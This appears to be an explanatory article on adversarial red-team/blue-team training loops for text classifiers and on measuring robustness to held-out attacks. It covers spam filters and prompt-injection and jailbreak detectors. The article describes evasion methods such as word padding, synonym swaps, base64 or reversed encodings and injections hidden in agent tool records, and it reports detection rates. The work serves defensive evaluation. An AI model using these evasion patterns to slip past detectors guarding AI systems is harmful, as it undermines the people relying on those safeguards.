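# Red team and blue team training loops for text classifiers, and how robustness to held-out attacks is measured

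## What do a red team and a blue team do to a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category. The most familiar example is the spam filter, which separates spam from legitimate email. Websites use classifiers to find insults and hate speech in comments, and companies that run chatbots use them to find dangerous requests. In all these uses, somebody wants the classifier to fail. A spammer rewrites an advertisement until it reaches the inbox, so a filter that did well on last year's mail can do badly on this year's.

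A red team searches for texts that the classifier gets wrong, before real attackers find them. The team may be a group of people or a program. A blue team then retrains or adjusts the classifier so that it gets those texts right, and the two teams can repeat this for as many rounds as their resources allow. It is harder to find out whether the improved classifier also resists attacks that were not included in its training.

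Researchers have run such exercises on several kinds of classifier besides spam filters. Offensive-language classifiers flag insults, threats and hate speech in comments or conversation. A textual-entailment classifier reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other, as "a man is making music" does from "a man is playing the guitar". An injury classifier flags a passage of fiction if a character gets hurt. Jailbreak detectors look for requests worded to make a chatbot give help that it should refuse. Prompt-injection detectors look for instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or an email for an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) to read and obey. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents rather than classifiers, separates these last two attacks by who controls the input. Refusal is enough against a jailbreak, where the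 user is the attacker, but an innocent user whose document contains a prompt injection still needs the rest of the document.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier has two parts: a function f that turns a text x into a number, the score, and a threshold t that turns the number into a decision. The classifier flags x if f(x) is above t. In older spam filters the arithmetic is easy to follow. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 paper, describe the naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, which starts from how common spam is overall and adds one term for each word in the message:

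score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds log 4, about 1.39, to the score, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. Newer classifiers replace the sum with a neural network, which can use word order, but the network still produces a score and somebody has to choose the threshold.

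Suppose that a filter receives 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, and that a red team then rewrites the 90 harmful messages that the filter caught. The counts might look like this:

| Messages | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Harmful, before the attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful, after the attack | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, which is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through, which is 10% before the attack and 37% after it. The attack success rate is the share of attacked messages on which the attack achieves its aim. The red team attacked 90 messages and got 27 of them through, so its success rate is 30%. Researchers usually leave out inputs that the classifier already got wrong, like the other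 ten harmful messages here, because they needed no attack. Dividing all 37 missed messages by all 100 harmful ones would give 37% instead, so the denominator is worth checking before comparing two papers.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. In the example, it falls only from 97.3% to 94.8%, although almost four times as many harmful messages get through. A filter that flagged nothing would score 90.9%.

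The blue team can reduce the false negative rate just by lowering the filter's threshold. The filter will then catch more of the rewritten messages without having learned anything, but it will also flag more harmless ones. Lowd and Meek therefore compared false negative rates with each filter's threshold set to give a false positive rate of 10%. They concede that 10% sounds excessive and attribute part of it to their labels, which came from volunteer Hotmail users who sometimes mislabelled a message or disagreed about what spam is. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to attack.

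An attack success rate also means little unless it is reported with the effort the attack required. Lowd and Meek studied spammers who pad a message with words typical of legitimate mail, and measured how many words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. Against naive Bayes, spammers needed 112 words if they chose them from public collections of text, without any access to the filter. They needed 59 if they could send about 3,000 test messages through the filter to see which words helped, and 29 if they could send about 62,000.

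### Adversarial examples, and why text is awkward

An adversarial example is an input made to be misclassified, but whose true label is still clear to a careful human. The idea took hold in image recognition, where it is easier to define. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) gives the standard definition: if a classifier F assigns the correct label y to an input x, the attacker looks for a small change δ, below some limit ε, such that F(x + δ) ≠ y. With images, the limit can be so small that people can't see the change. An altered picture of a cat then still shows a cat, and nobody needs to recheck the label.

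Even a one-word edit to a sentence is perceptible, and it can change the meaning a great deal. For example, changing one word turns the insult "Everybody thinks you are stupid" into "Nobody thinks you are stupid", which is not an insult. If a red-team program makes this swap and the classifier stops flagging the sentence, the program will record a success even though the classifier is right. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, a study of offensive-language detection, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) say that methods from image recognition are harder to apply to language partly because small edits can change meaning this much.

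Many edits preserve the meaning of a text. Huq and Pervin reproduce a film review that a classifier had marked as negative with 78% confidence. An attack program changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar substitutions, and the classifier then marked the review as positive with 60% confidence. Readers would still consider the review negative, so this is a proper adversarial example. But the survey also lists replacement by antonyms among the word-level attacks, and an antonym is quite likely to change the true label. It also notes that one early method, which picked replacement words at random, produced sentences that lost their original meaning and grammar.

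Somebody therefore has to check the labels. Without that check, the attack success rate counts the red team's mistakes as the classifier's. If the blue team then retrains on the same unchecked examples, it will teach the classifier to flag "Nobody thinks you are stupid", and the false positive rate will rise. Checking a label can also require the surrounding conversation. One message that Dinan and colleagues collected, "reading the menu doesnt count", looks harmless until one learns that it answers a person who has just said that they cook occasionally but prefer to read.

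### Where the terms come from

The colours come from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the phrase "red team" to the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says red was chosen because the enemy was Soviet, but if the Prussian history is right, the convention was already more than a century old. In *Red Team*, a review of Micah Zenko's book of that name, Cancian (2017) recalls military maps with friendly forces in blue and the enemy in red, and the habit of "turning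 the map around" to think like the opponent.

Computer security adopted the terms. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a red team as people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, and a blue team as the people who defend against them. It also mentions a white team, a neutral group that referees. In work on text classifiers, whoever checks the labels does the white team's job, though the name rarely appears in papers. "Purple teaming" means that red and blue work together, and He and colleagues apply the term to attacking a model and then training it on the successful attacks.

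Majumdar and colleagues think that red teaming was originally an exercise in critical thinking, which could question whether to build a system at all, and that the AI industry has narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models. That is a fair criticism of how companies assess their products. But in a training loop for a classifier, the red team has a narrow task by design, which is to supply the blue team with mistakes to train on.

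### From spam filters to "build it, break it, fix it"

Spammers and engineers were running this loop before anyone studied it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) describes how simple spam filters worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Once the filters could detect these tricks, spammers moved on to new ones. Engineers repaired the filters by hand each time. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary change in the data, such as when everybody starts to advertise a new product, because here the data change in response to the classifier.

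"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) models spam filtering as a game. The adversary may alter spam but not legitimate mail, and every alteration has a cost. For each message the filter would block, the adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if the cost is less than the gain from getting through. Spammers won't edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything, so altered messages largely remain spam. The classifier then adjusts itself to the altered messages it expects. Most of the paper covers a single move by each player and assumes that each knows the other's costs and gains. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the attacker unrealistic, since the attacker is assumed to know the filter completely but nothing about its adjustments.

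A more practical template came from secure programming. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reports on three contests held in 2015, with 116 teams in total. Teams first wrote a program to a given specification, then looked for defects in one another's programs and submitted a test case for each. Finally, the builders repaired the defects the breakers had found. The organisers accepted a report of incorrect behaviour only if a reference program, the oracle, passed the test and the accused program failed it. In the spring contest, they used the oracle to reject 15,314 of 24,796 submitted test cases.

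Dinan and colleagues trace their method to these contests. By their account, Ettinger and colleagues applied the building and breaking to language in 2017, with one group of researchers making systems for tasks such as sentiment analysis and another writing examples to defeat them. Dinan and colleagues replaced the researchers with paid crowdworkers, added the fixing phase by retraining an offensive-language classifier on what the workers found, and repeated the sequence. They could not carry over the oracle, because no reference program can determine whether a sentence is offensive, and one that could would make the classifier unnecessary. People have to judge the sentences instead.

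### Learning one attack and little else

Retraining fixes the mistakes that the red team found, but it may not fix any others. Suppose the red team disguises spam by replacing letters with digits. After retraining, the classifier might recognise the disguised words, or it might treat any digit inside a word as a sign of spam. Either approach would do very well on more spam disguised this way. The difference would show only when a spammer used punctuation marks instead, or when a customer mentioned a product code.

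Lowd and Meek's own defence leaves this question open. They built two lists of 1,000 innocent-looking words, one with a quick search and one with a more thorough one, and padded spam with words from each until it passed the filter or they had added 100 words. A naive Bayes filter let through 63% of the spam it had previously blocked when they used the quick list, and 87% when they used the thorough one. A maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) let through more than 99% with either list. They then retrained the filters on padded spam and tested them on different messages. Every retrained filter blocked about as much padded spam as the original had blocked of unpadded spam.

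That recovery is impressive, but Lowd and Meek tested each filter on new messages padded with words from the same list, quick or thorough, that it had been retrained on. They did not report how either filter fared against the other list, or against a fresh list found by probing the retrained filter. The defence depends on engineers retraining a filter faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" they can do.

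Counting successful attacks is not enough, because many of them may exploit the same weakness. In the spring programming contest, builders resolved 2,252 of the accepted test cases with 375 fixes, or about six per fix, and the scoring rules divided the points for a defect among all the teams that had found it. Text classifiers have no equivalent way to count distinct defects. He et al. warn, from their work on agents, that training on thousands of rephrased versions of one attack may fix one weakness and leave the model exposed to others. To check for this, the blue team needs a held-out attack, which is kept out of training and differs from the training attacks in more than wording.

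## How does the training loop work, and what changes when it is repeated?

In outline, the loop has six steps:

1. Train a first classifier on ordinary labelled text, and start an empty pool of attacks.
2. Let the red team search for texts that the current classifier gets wrong.
3. Have somebody else check the labels, and discard any text whose true label is unclear or has changed.
4. Add the remaining texts to the pool.
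5. Retrain the classifier on a mixture of attacks from the pool and clean text, which nobody has written or altered to fool it.
6. Save a copy of the classifier (a checkpoint) and go back to step 2.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues use nearly this algorithm with automated attacks, but they check only a sample of the labels. The checkpoints let the blue team run the attacks from round 2 against the classifier from round 5 to see whether later training has undone an earlier repair.

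### Choices inside the loop

The blue team has to decide how much the attackers may see. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on textual entailment with paid crowdworkers, who saw the classifier's prediction after every sentence they wrote. Each worker wrote ten sentences about the same paragraph, which gave them time to learn how the classifier behaved. The researchers found that this led to harder examples.

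An attack program can use the classifier's gradient as well as its prediction. The gradient indicates how sensitive the classifier's error is to each word. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes an attack that replaces words with synonyms, using the gradient to rank all the words at once and decide which to replace first. Older attacks of this kind rank the words by deleting each one in turn and running the classifier again. With the gradient ranking and a smaller program for checking that the meaning is preserved, the attack took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler, a well-known older attack. A faster attack lets the blue team run more attacks in each round, or more rounds.

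Having people check labels is expensive, but it removes many sentences. In the study by Wallace and colleagues, other workers labelled each sentence without seeing the intended answer. A sentence was kept if three out of three agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five. Its writer earned a bonus only if it fooled the classifier and passed the check. The researchers discarded 37% of the sentences written against the regularly updated classifier, compared with 30% of those written with no classifier to fool. People trying to fool a classifier seem to write more ambiguous sentences, so a loop without label checks would probably train on more wrong labels than ordinary data collection does.

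Retraining also requires harmless text. All the messages that Dinan and colleagues collected from their attackers were offensive, and a classifier retrained on those alone could score perfectly by flagging everything. They therefore added nine safe messages from a collection of small talk for every offensive one. The classifier might still learn to recognise small talk rather than harmlessness. Wallace and colleagues reduced that risk by having the same workers write examples with both labels.

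A round can last anywhere from a fraction of a second to a day. Wallace and colleagues collected 550 sentences per round, which took about 24 hours. Image researchers often generate new attacks for every batch, the small group of examples used for a single update of the classifier. Text attacks are usually too slow for this, partly because they run other neural networks to check each edit. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* recommends generating them once per epoch, one full pass through the training data. With longer intervals, the blue team trains more on attacks made against an earlier version of the classifier.

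Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because scores had begun to level off on validation examples set aside from each round. This was a reasonable way to save money. But the validation examples came from the same kinds of workers, doing the same task, as the training examples, so the plateau means that more of the same data would help little. A different red team might still find plenty of mistakes.

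### The objective that the loop approximates

Researchers usually justify the loop with a formula from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper about image classifiers. Adapted to text, it reads:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

θ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is a text and its true label, and S(x) is the set of versions of the text that the attacker may produce. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's score moves away from the right answer. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the version of each text with the highest loss. E averages these losses over all texts, and the defender picks the parameters that make the average as low as possible.

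If the defender could bring this average close to zero, practically no allowed attack would work, including attacks that nobody had yet thought of. That guarantee is much stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it covers only what is in S(x). For images, Mądry and colleagues could define S precisely, as all changes to each pixel smaller than a fixed amount, but nobody can write down all the rewordings that leave a sentence offensive. In practice, the label check in step 3 of the loop decides whether each reworded text belongs in S(x). For a spam filter, S(x) contains only x itself when x is legitimate mail, since spammers cannot edit other people's messages.

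The loop approximates the formula in a simple way. The red team looks for the worst version of each text, and the blue team trains on that version as if it were an ordinary example. If the red team really found the worst version every time, each training step would push the parameters in the right direction. But the red team finds only the worst version that it happens to try. Call that version x̂. Then

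L(θ, x̂, y) ≤ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y)

so the loss that the blue team sees is a lower bound on the loss that it wants to reduce. Pushing down a lower bound need not push down the quantity above it.

With text, the difference can be enormous. If a sentence has 20 words and each has five possible synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* says that a search may need to run the classifier tens of thousands of times to produce a single adversarial example. Even that many runs would cover only a tiny fraction of the versions, and there are other kinds of attack besides synonym substitution. Suppose that a retrained filter misses 5% of spam altered with synonyms and 60% of spam padded with innocent words. A red team that tests only synonym substitutions will report a 5% miss rate. Another round may lower that to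 4% without changing the miss rate for padded spam.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their search came close to the maximum loss. For each of five example images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But that result concerns small changes to pixels, and restarting a synonym attack 100,000 times would never produce a padded message. They also describe training against several different attackers as a better approximation of the maximum, and this advice does apply to text.

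### Who moves first

The formula assumes that the defender fixes θ first and the attacker then responds with full knowledge of it. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, and *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) describes adversarial training this way. The formula also assumes that the game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

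Dalvi and colleagues made neither assumption in their spam game, where the filter adjusts after the spammer has moved. In one test on 481 spam messages, the original filter missed 94. After the spammer added innocent words, it missed all 481. The adjusted filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. This test used the same attack the filter had been adjusted for, so it does not show whether the filter would catch other attacks.

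They also considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. They proved that one always exists if every possible edit either has a cost of one unit or is forbidden. But they judged that computing one is generally intractable because there are so many possible filters and editing plans. They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally, and is no guide to playing against one who doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) computes an exact equilibrium for a different model. In that equilibrium, the defender chooses at random among several classifiers, with fixed probabilities.

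A spam filter is normally in use before spammers write the messages meant to beat it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore treat the filter's designer as the leader, who moves first. Unlike the attacker in the min-max formula, their spammer minimises his own loss, regardless of the harm to the filter. The designer predicts the spammer's best reply to each possible filter and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. They warn against playing a Nash strategy if the spammer can probe the filter or behaves irrationally, or if the game has more than one equilibrium.

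The researchers trained several kinds of filter on small samples of old email and tested them on later email from four collections. In pairwise comparisons, their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression 57 times and significantly worse 5 times. It did significantly better than a filter built on a Nash equilibrium only 16 times and significantly worse 14 times. Planning for an attacker's reply clearly helped, while the order of play mattered much less. However, the senders had never encountered these filters, so the experiment measured how well each filter held up on later email rather than how well it handled an attacker responding to it.

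Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider it pessimistic to assume a fully informed follower, since email providers don't publish their filters. They recommend modelling the situation as a repeated game with simultaneous moves if the defender can add every attack to the training data and update the filter. A training loop is close to this, because the blue team reacts to the attacks it has already seen and does not try to predict the next ones. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) makes a similar point about ordinary adversarial training, which treats the attack as fixed while it adjusts the classifier. The paper adds a term for how the attack will change in response.

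### Cycling and forgetting

A small example shows what can go wrong when a blue team only reacts. Suppose spammers have three tactics: replacing letters with digits, putting punctuation inside words, and padding the message with innocent words. A filter that hasn't trained on these tactics lets through 90% of spam that uses digits, 80% that uses punctuation and 70% that uses padding. Once the filter has trained on a tactic, it lets through only 10% of spam that uses it. In each round, the red team uses whichever tactic works best against the current filter. One blue team retrains only on the attacks from the latest round, while another retrains on the attacks from all rounds so far.

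| Round | Attack on the filter trained on the latest round | Success | Attack on the filter trained on all rounds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digits | 90% | Digits | 90% |
| 2 | Punctuation | 80% | Punctuation | 80% |
| 3 | Digits | 90% | Padding | 70% |
| 4 | Punctuation | 80% | Any of the three | 10% |
| 5 | Digits | 90% | Any of the three | 10% |

The blue team that keeps only the latest attacks makes no progress. When it trains on punctuation, the filter loses its resistance to digits, an effect machine-learning researchers call forgetting, so the red team goes back to digits. This blue team never sees padding, because one of the other tactics always works better. The blue team that keeps every attack has dealt with all three tactics after three rounds. Real classifiers usually forget more gradually, but the pattern is the same.

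Dalvi and colleagues ran into such a cycle when they let their spam game continue for more rounds. Their spammer padded messages with the words that the current filter rated most innocent. The next filter was trained on the padded mail, in which those words were now common in spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter after that was trained on spam without those words and rated them innocent again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two values. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that even in a simple setting where a robust equilibrium exists, the two sides can cycle like this and never reach it if each keeps choosing its best reply to the other's last move.

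The example assumes that a single filter can resist all three tactics at once. Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, so a small classifier may have to give up resistance to one tactic to resist another. If it could resist only one tactic at a time, the blue team could keep three versions of the filter and choose one at random for each message, using the version trained on digits 42.5% of the time, the one trained on punctuation 34.2% and the one trained on padding 23.3%. Every tactic would then get about 56% of spam through, so the red team would gain nothing by switching. If the red team used digits, punctuation and padding for 29%, 33% and 38% of its messages, the blue team couldn't gain by changing its proportions either, and the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium. Letting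 through 56% of spam is a poor result, but it is better than alternating between 80% and 90%.

Fictitious play is a method for finding such an equilibrium by repetition. In each round, both players choose the best reply to the opponent's average play so far, instead of to the latest move. George Brown proposed the method in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average play approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. A blue team does its part of fictitious play when it retrains on the whole pool and gives every round equal weight.

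The red team usually attacks only the latest classifier, not the earlier ones. Dinan and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring crowdworkers, from the second round on, to write messages that fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. They also trained on attacks from all earlier rounds. Their classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed offensive messages and false alarms, rose on first-round attacks from 71.8 out of 100 after one round of retraining to 78.2 after three. They did not train a classifier on the latest round alone for comparison. Robinson's theorem also requires exact best replies, which neither crowdworkers nor retrained neural networks provide, so it supports keeping old attacks but does not guarantee that the loop will converge.

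The drawback of keeping old attacks is that the pool grows every round. Howe and colleagues keep all of them but train more often on recent attacks and on those that are hardest for the classifier, a compromise between the approaches of the two blue teams in the example.

### When the red team's success rate falls

In most loops, the red team succeeds less often as the rounds go by. The classifier may have become more robust, or the attackers may have become tired, careless, or stuck on a single tactic that no longer works. In the spam example, if the red team had known only about digits and the blue team had trained on its attacks, the red team's success rate would have fallen from 90% in round 1 to 10% in round 2. That is a faster fall than in either column of the table, but punctuation would still have got 80% of spam through.

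Researchers can check whether attackers are getting worse by having them attack a classifier that never changes. Wallace and colleagues had a separate group of workers attack the original classifier for all 20 rounds. That group's success rate stayed roughly level, apart from differences between individual workers, while the success rate against the updated classifier fell. Both groups worked under the same conditions and at the same times of day, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall.

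The figures that Dinan and colleagues report allow a similar check, because they ran every message through the original classifier as well as the latest one:

| Round | Messages that got past the original classifier | Messages that got past both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 74.3% (only one classifier existed) |
| 2 | 75.8% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 18.3% |

The workers' messages were at least as effective against the original classifier in round 3 as in round 1, so retraining, rather than weaker attacks, must account for most of the fall in the right-hand column.

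Neither check can detect a red team that has stopped finding new kinds of attack. A red team that kept replacing letters with digits would do as well as before against the original classifier and much worse against the retrained one. To detect this, researchers have to give the red team something new to try. Dinan and colleagues did so after their third round, when they let workers write replies within a conversation instead of isolated messages. Workers could earn up to five points for fooling the classifiers, and their average score had fallen from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. It rose to 2.89 when they had a conversation to work with, even though the classifier had been through another round of training. Many workers had found that they could use the context to suggest something offensive without saying it outright. The low score in the third round showed that the classifier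 had become harder to fool, but only with isolated messages.

An attack program with a fixed amount of computing can become too weak for the classifier it is attacking. Howe and colleagues increased the strength of their attack from round to round because, at a fixed strength, it hardly ever succeeded in later rounds. An attack program that is itself being trained may also settle on a few similar attacks.

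An example from Go, rather than text classification, shows that testing against a fixed attacker can be misleading. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that learned to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by steering games into an unusual kind of position. KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its training games from such positions. The attacker's success dropped steadily, and in one test against a later version it won none of 50 games. When the researchers trained the same attacker further, it beat KataGo again, although this took more computing than attacking a version that had not trained on those positions.

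## What makes an attack held out?

The term "held out" means little unless researchers say how the attack differs from those used in training. Suppose a blue team has retrained a spam filter on messages in which a program replaced letters with digits. The table lists six ways to test the filter on messages it has never seen, ordered roughly from least new to most new.

| What is new | Example | What a good score supports |
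|---|---|---|
| The texts | Other messages altered by the same program | The filter has not simply memorised its training messages |
| The round | Messages that the same red team writes against the retrained filter | The filter can withstand some more effort by that team |
| The method | Messages with letters replaced by symbols, such as "$" for "s" | The filter recognises disguised letters, not only digits |
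| The family of methods | Messages padded with innocent words | The filter resists at least one attack that does not disguise letters |
| The dataset or author | Disguised spam that another company collected from its own users | The result does not depend on the topics, layout or labels of one collection |
| The threat model (what the attacker may change) | Spam inserted into a genuine newsletter | The filter still works when the attacker controls only part of the message |

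Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters passed the first kind of test. Dinan and colleagues ran the second kind with their second round of crowdworker attacks.

The distinction between a new method and a new family is not sharp, but it can change the result. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a classifier on artificial prompts, some of which contained malicious instructions. The training data included no encoded instructions, such as ones written backwards or in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The classifier caught only 18.2% of them. In another run, Akhi added 24 attacks to the training data. Some used two of the study's five encodings, and the rest split an instruction into pieces for the chatbot to join. The classifier then caught every test attack, including the encoded ones, which all used the other three encodings.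 Encoding was a new family for the first classifier, but only the particular encodings were new for the second.

Akhi's classifier also did poorly on a new dataset. Without the 24 extra examples, it caught 22.2% of 60 injections that people had written for a public collection.

An attack can be held out even if its wording is in the training data, as long as the threat model is new. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined fifteen released detectors of prompt injection. One, PIGuard, had been trained on 53 of a set of 62 malicious instructions, each in a short prompt. Liu hid all 62 in product names within the records that a shop's database returns to an AI agent, so the attacker controlled only a small part of the text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless records, PIGuard had no advantage on the instructions it had trained on, catching 52.1% of the records that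 contained them and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine.

The table's order is only approximate, and a single test can be new in several respects. A familiar attack in another company's mail may be harder to catch than an unfamiliar attack in the kind of mail the filter was trained on.

### New attacks need new harmless texts

The classifier behind Akhi's perfect score on the other encodings had learned to treat encoded text as an attack, rather than to recognize malicious content within it. Akhi tested for this with further prompts, half malicious and half harmless, in formats that appeared nowhere in the original data. The 24 extra training attacks raised detection of malicious encoded prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%, but they also reduced the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier allowed from 92.0% to 9.3%.

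In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) trained a classifier on short prompts and tested it on documents with hidden instructions. Biswas discarded the classifier because it flagged almost every document, including the harmless ones. Its detection rate alone would have looked excellent, so a held-out test also needs harmless texts that are new in the same way as the attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a test that partly meets this need. Its attacks come from one unfamiliar dataset, and its harmless prompts, which contain attack-like wording, come from another.

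### Training, development and final attacks

Researchers usually fit a classifier to training data, use development data to choose between versions of it, and measure the chosen version on test data. A blue team that wants to know how its classifier handles new kinds of attack has to put different kinds in each of these sets, instead of splitting the texts at random. It might train on spam with digits, use spam with punctuation to choose a checkpoint and a threshold, and keep padded spam for one final test. If it chose the checkpoint on more spam with digits, it would probably favour the version that had specialised most in digits.

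The final attacks no longer measure robustness fairly if the team also uses them to choose between checkpoints. Suppose the loop produces 20 checkpoints, each of which catches 70% of padded spam overall. On a sample of 100 padded messages, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best will average about 78%, so a team that picks that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate the classifier's robustness by about eight points. The real error would be smaller because checkpoints from the same loop resemble one another and are tested on the same messages, but it grows with every further choice the team makes using those messages.

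Thresholds raise the same problem. Liu used the same harmless texts to set each detector's threshold and to measure its false positive rate. Liu notes that this favours the detectors, because a company would have to choose the threshold in advance. The harmless texts therefore need a three-way split too.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which studies attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions, gives an example of a clean split. In each run, the researchers kept one of four attack families out of both training and validation, and they used separate harmless prompts for training, validation and testing. The validation attacks came from the same families as the training attacks. Using a separate family to choose the checkpoint would be more demanding, but this split still avoids inflating the final score by choosing a checkpoint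 on the held-out attacks.

Once a team changes the classifier in response to its failures on the final attacks, those attacks count as development attacks. A blue team that keeps running the loop therefore needs new held-out attacks.

### How a held-out attack becomes a known one

Near-duplicates are the simplest kind of leakage. Akhi also tried setting aside a random tenth of the training prompts for testing, and the classifier scored 100%. But Akhi had built the prompts from a limited number of templates, and 70.1% of those set aside began with the same 50 characters as a prompt that remained in training. When Akhi instead held out three attack types, accuracy was 75.5%, on a test where flagging everything would have scored 66.0%. That test also used new documents and wording throughout, but the classifier still caught every attack of the two types it had trained on and missed only attacks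 of the held-out types.

Training and test attacks can share templates even when no test attack appears in the training data. BIPIA, a public collection of prompt injections in emails, tables and code, divides its attack instructions into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half, so PIGuard's developers had apparently respected the division. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks from the test half, the best result of the fifteen detectors. But the same process generated both halves, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for AI agents, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks at the same false positive rate. Its BIPIA score measured how well it detects new texts from a known attack. Liu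 cites a 2025 evaluation by Mozilla.ai that nevertheless relied on BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects prompt injections effectively.

Liu's search could find only exact copies, so it gives a lower limit on the overlap. Outsiders cannot run even this search on detectors whose developers have not published their training data. Dates can sometimes rule out overlap. Liu also used a Llama model from Meta as a detector, and its training data ended six months before AgentDojo was released, so the data cannot include AgentDojo's attacks.

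A large test set may also contain little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of jailbreaks that all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A classifier could have scored perfectly on this set by recognising that request, without recognising the jailbreak. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

Very few examples are enough to make an attack known. Akhi's 24 extra attacks, drawn at random from the two main held-out types, raised accuracy on the remaining prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. A blue team that finds a weakness in its final test can remove it from the results by adding two dozen similar texts to the training data, and may still describe the attack as held out in its next report.

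### Holding out a whole dataset

Public collections of attacks differ in topic, layout and length, and a classifier can learn these differences instead of learning what an attack is. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates scores. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, as well as ordinary emails and questions.

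The classifiers were probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. Fomin's main probe was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, another Meta model. Classifiers that read the text directly might behave differently.

Fomin tested the probe in two ways. The first was five-fold cross-validation, which means shuffling all the prompts, dividing them into five parts, and testing on each part after training on the other four. The second was leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means testing on each dataset after training on all the others. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for the second test, which left 17 datasets.

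The headline measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It has a simple interpretation:

AUC = P(a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one)

The probe's AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. With the activations of three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

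The figure of 0.912 pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If their scores are on somewhat different scales, pooling them would lower the AUC by itself. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids that problem. Six of the datasets came with an official test set, which allowed this comparison:

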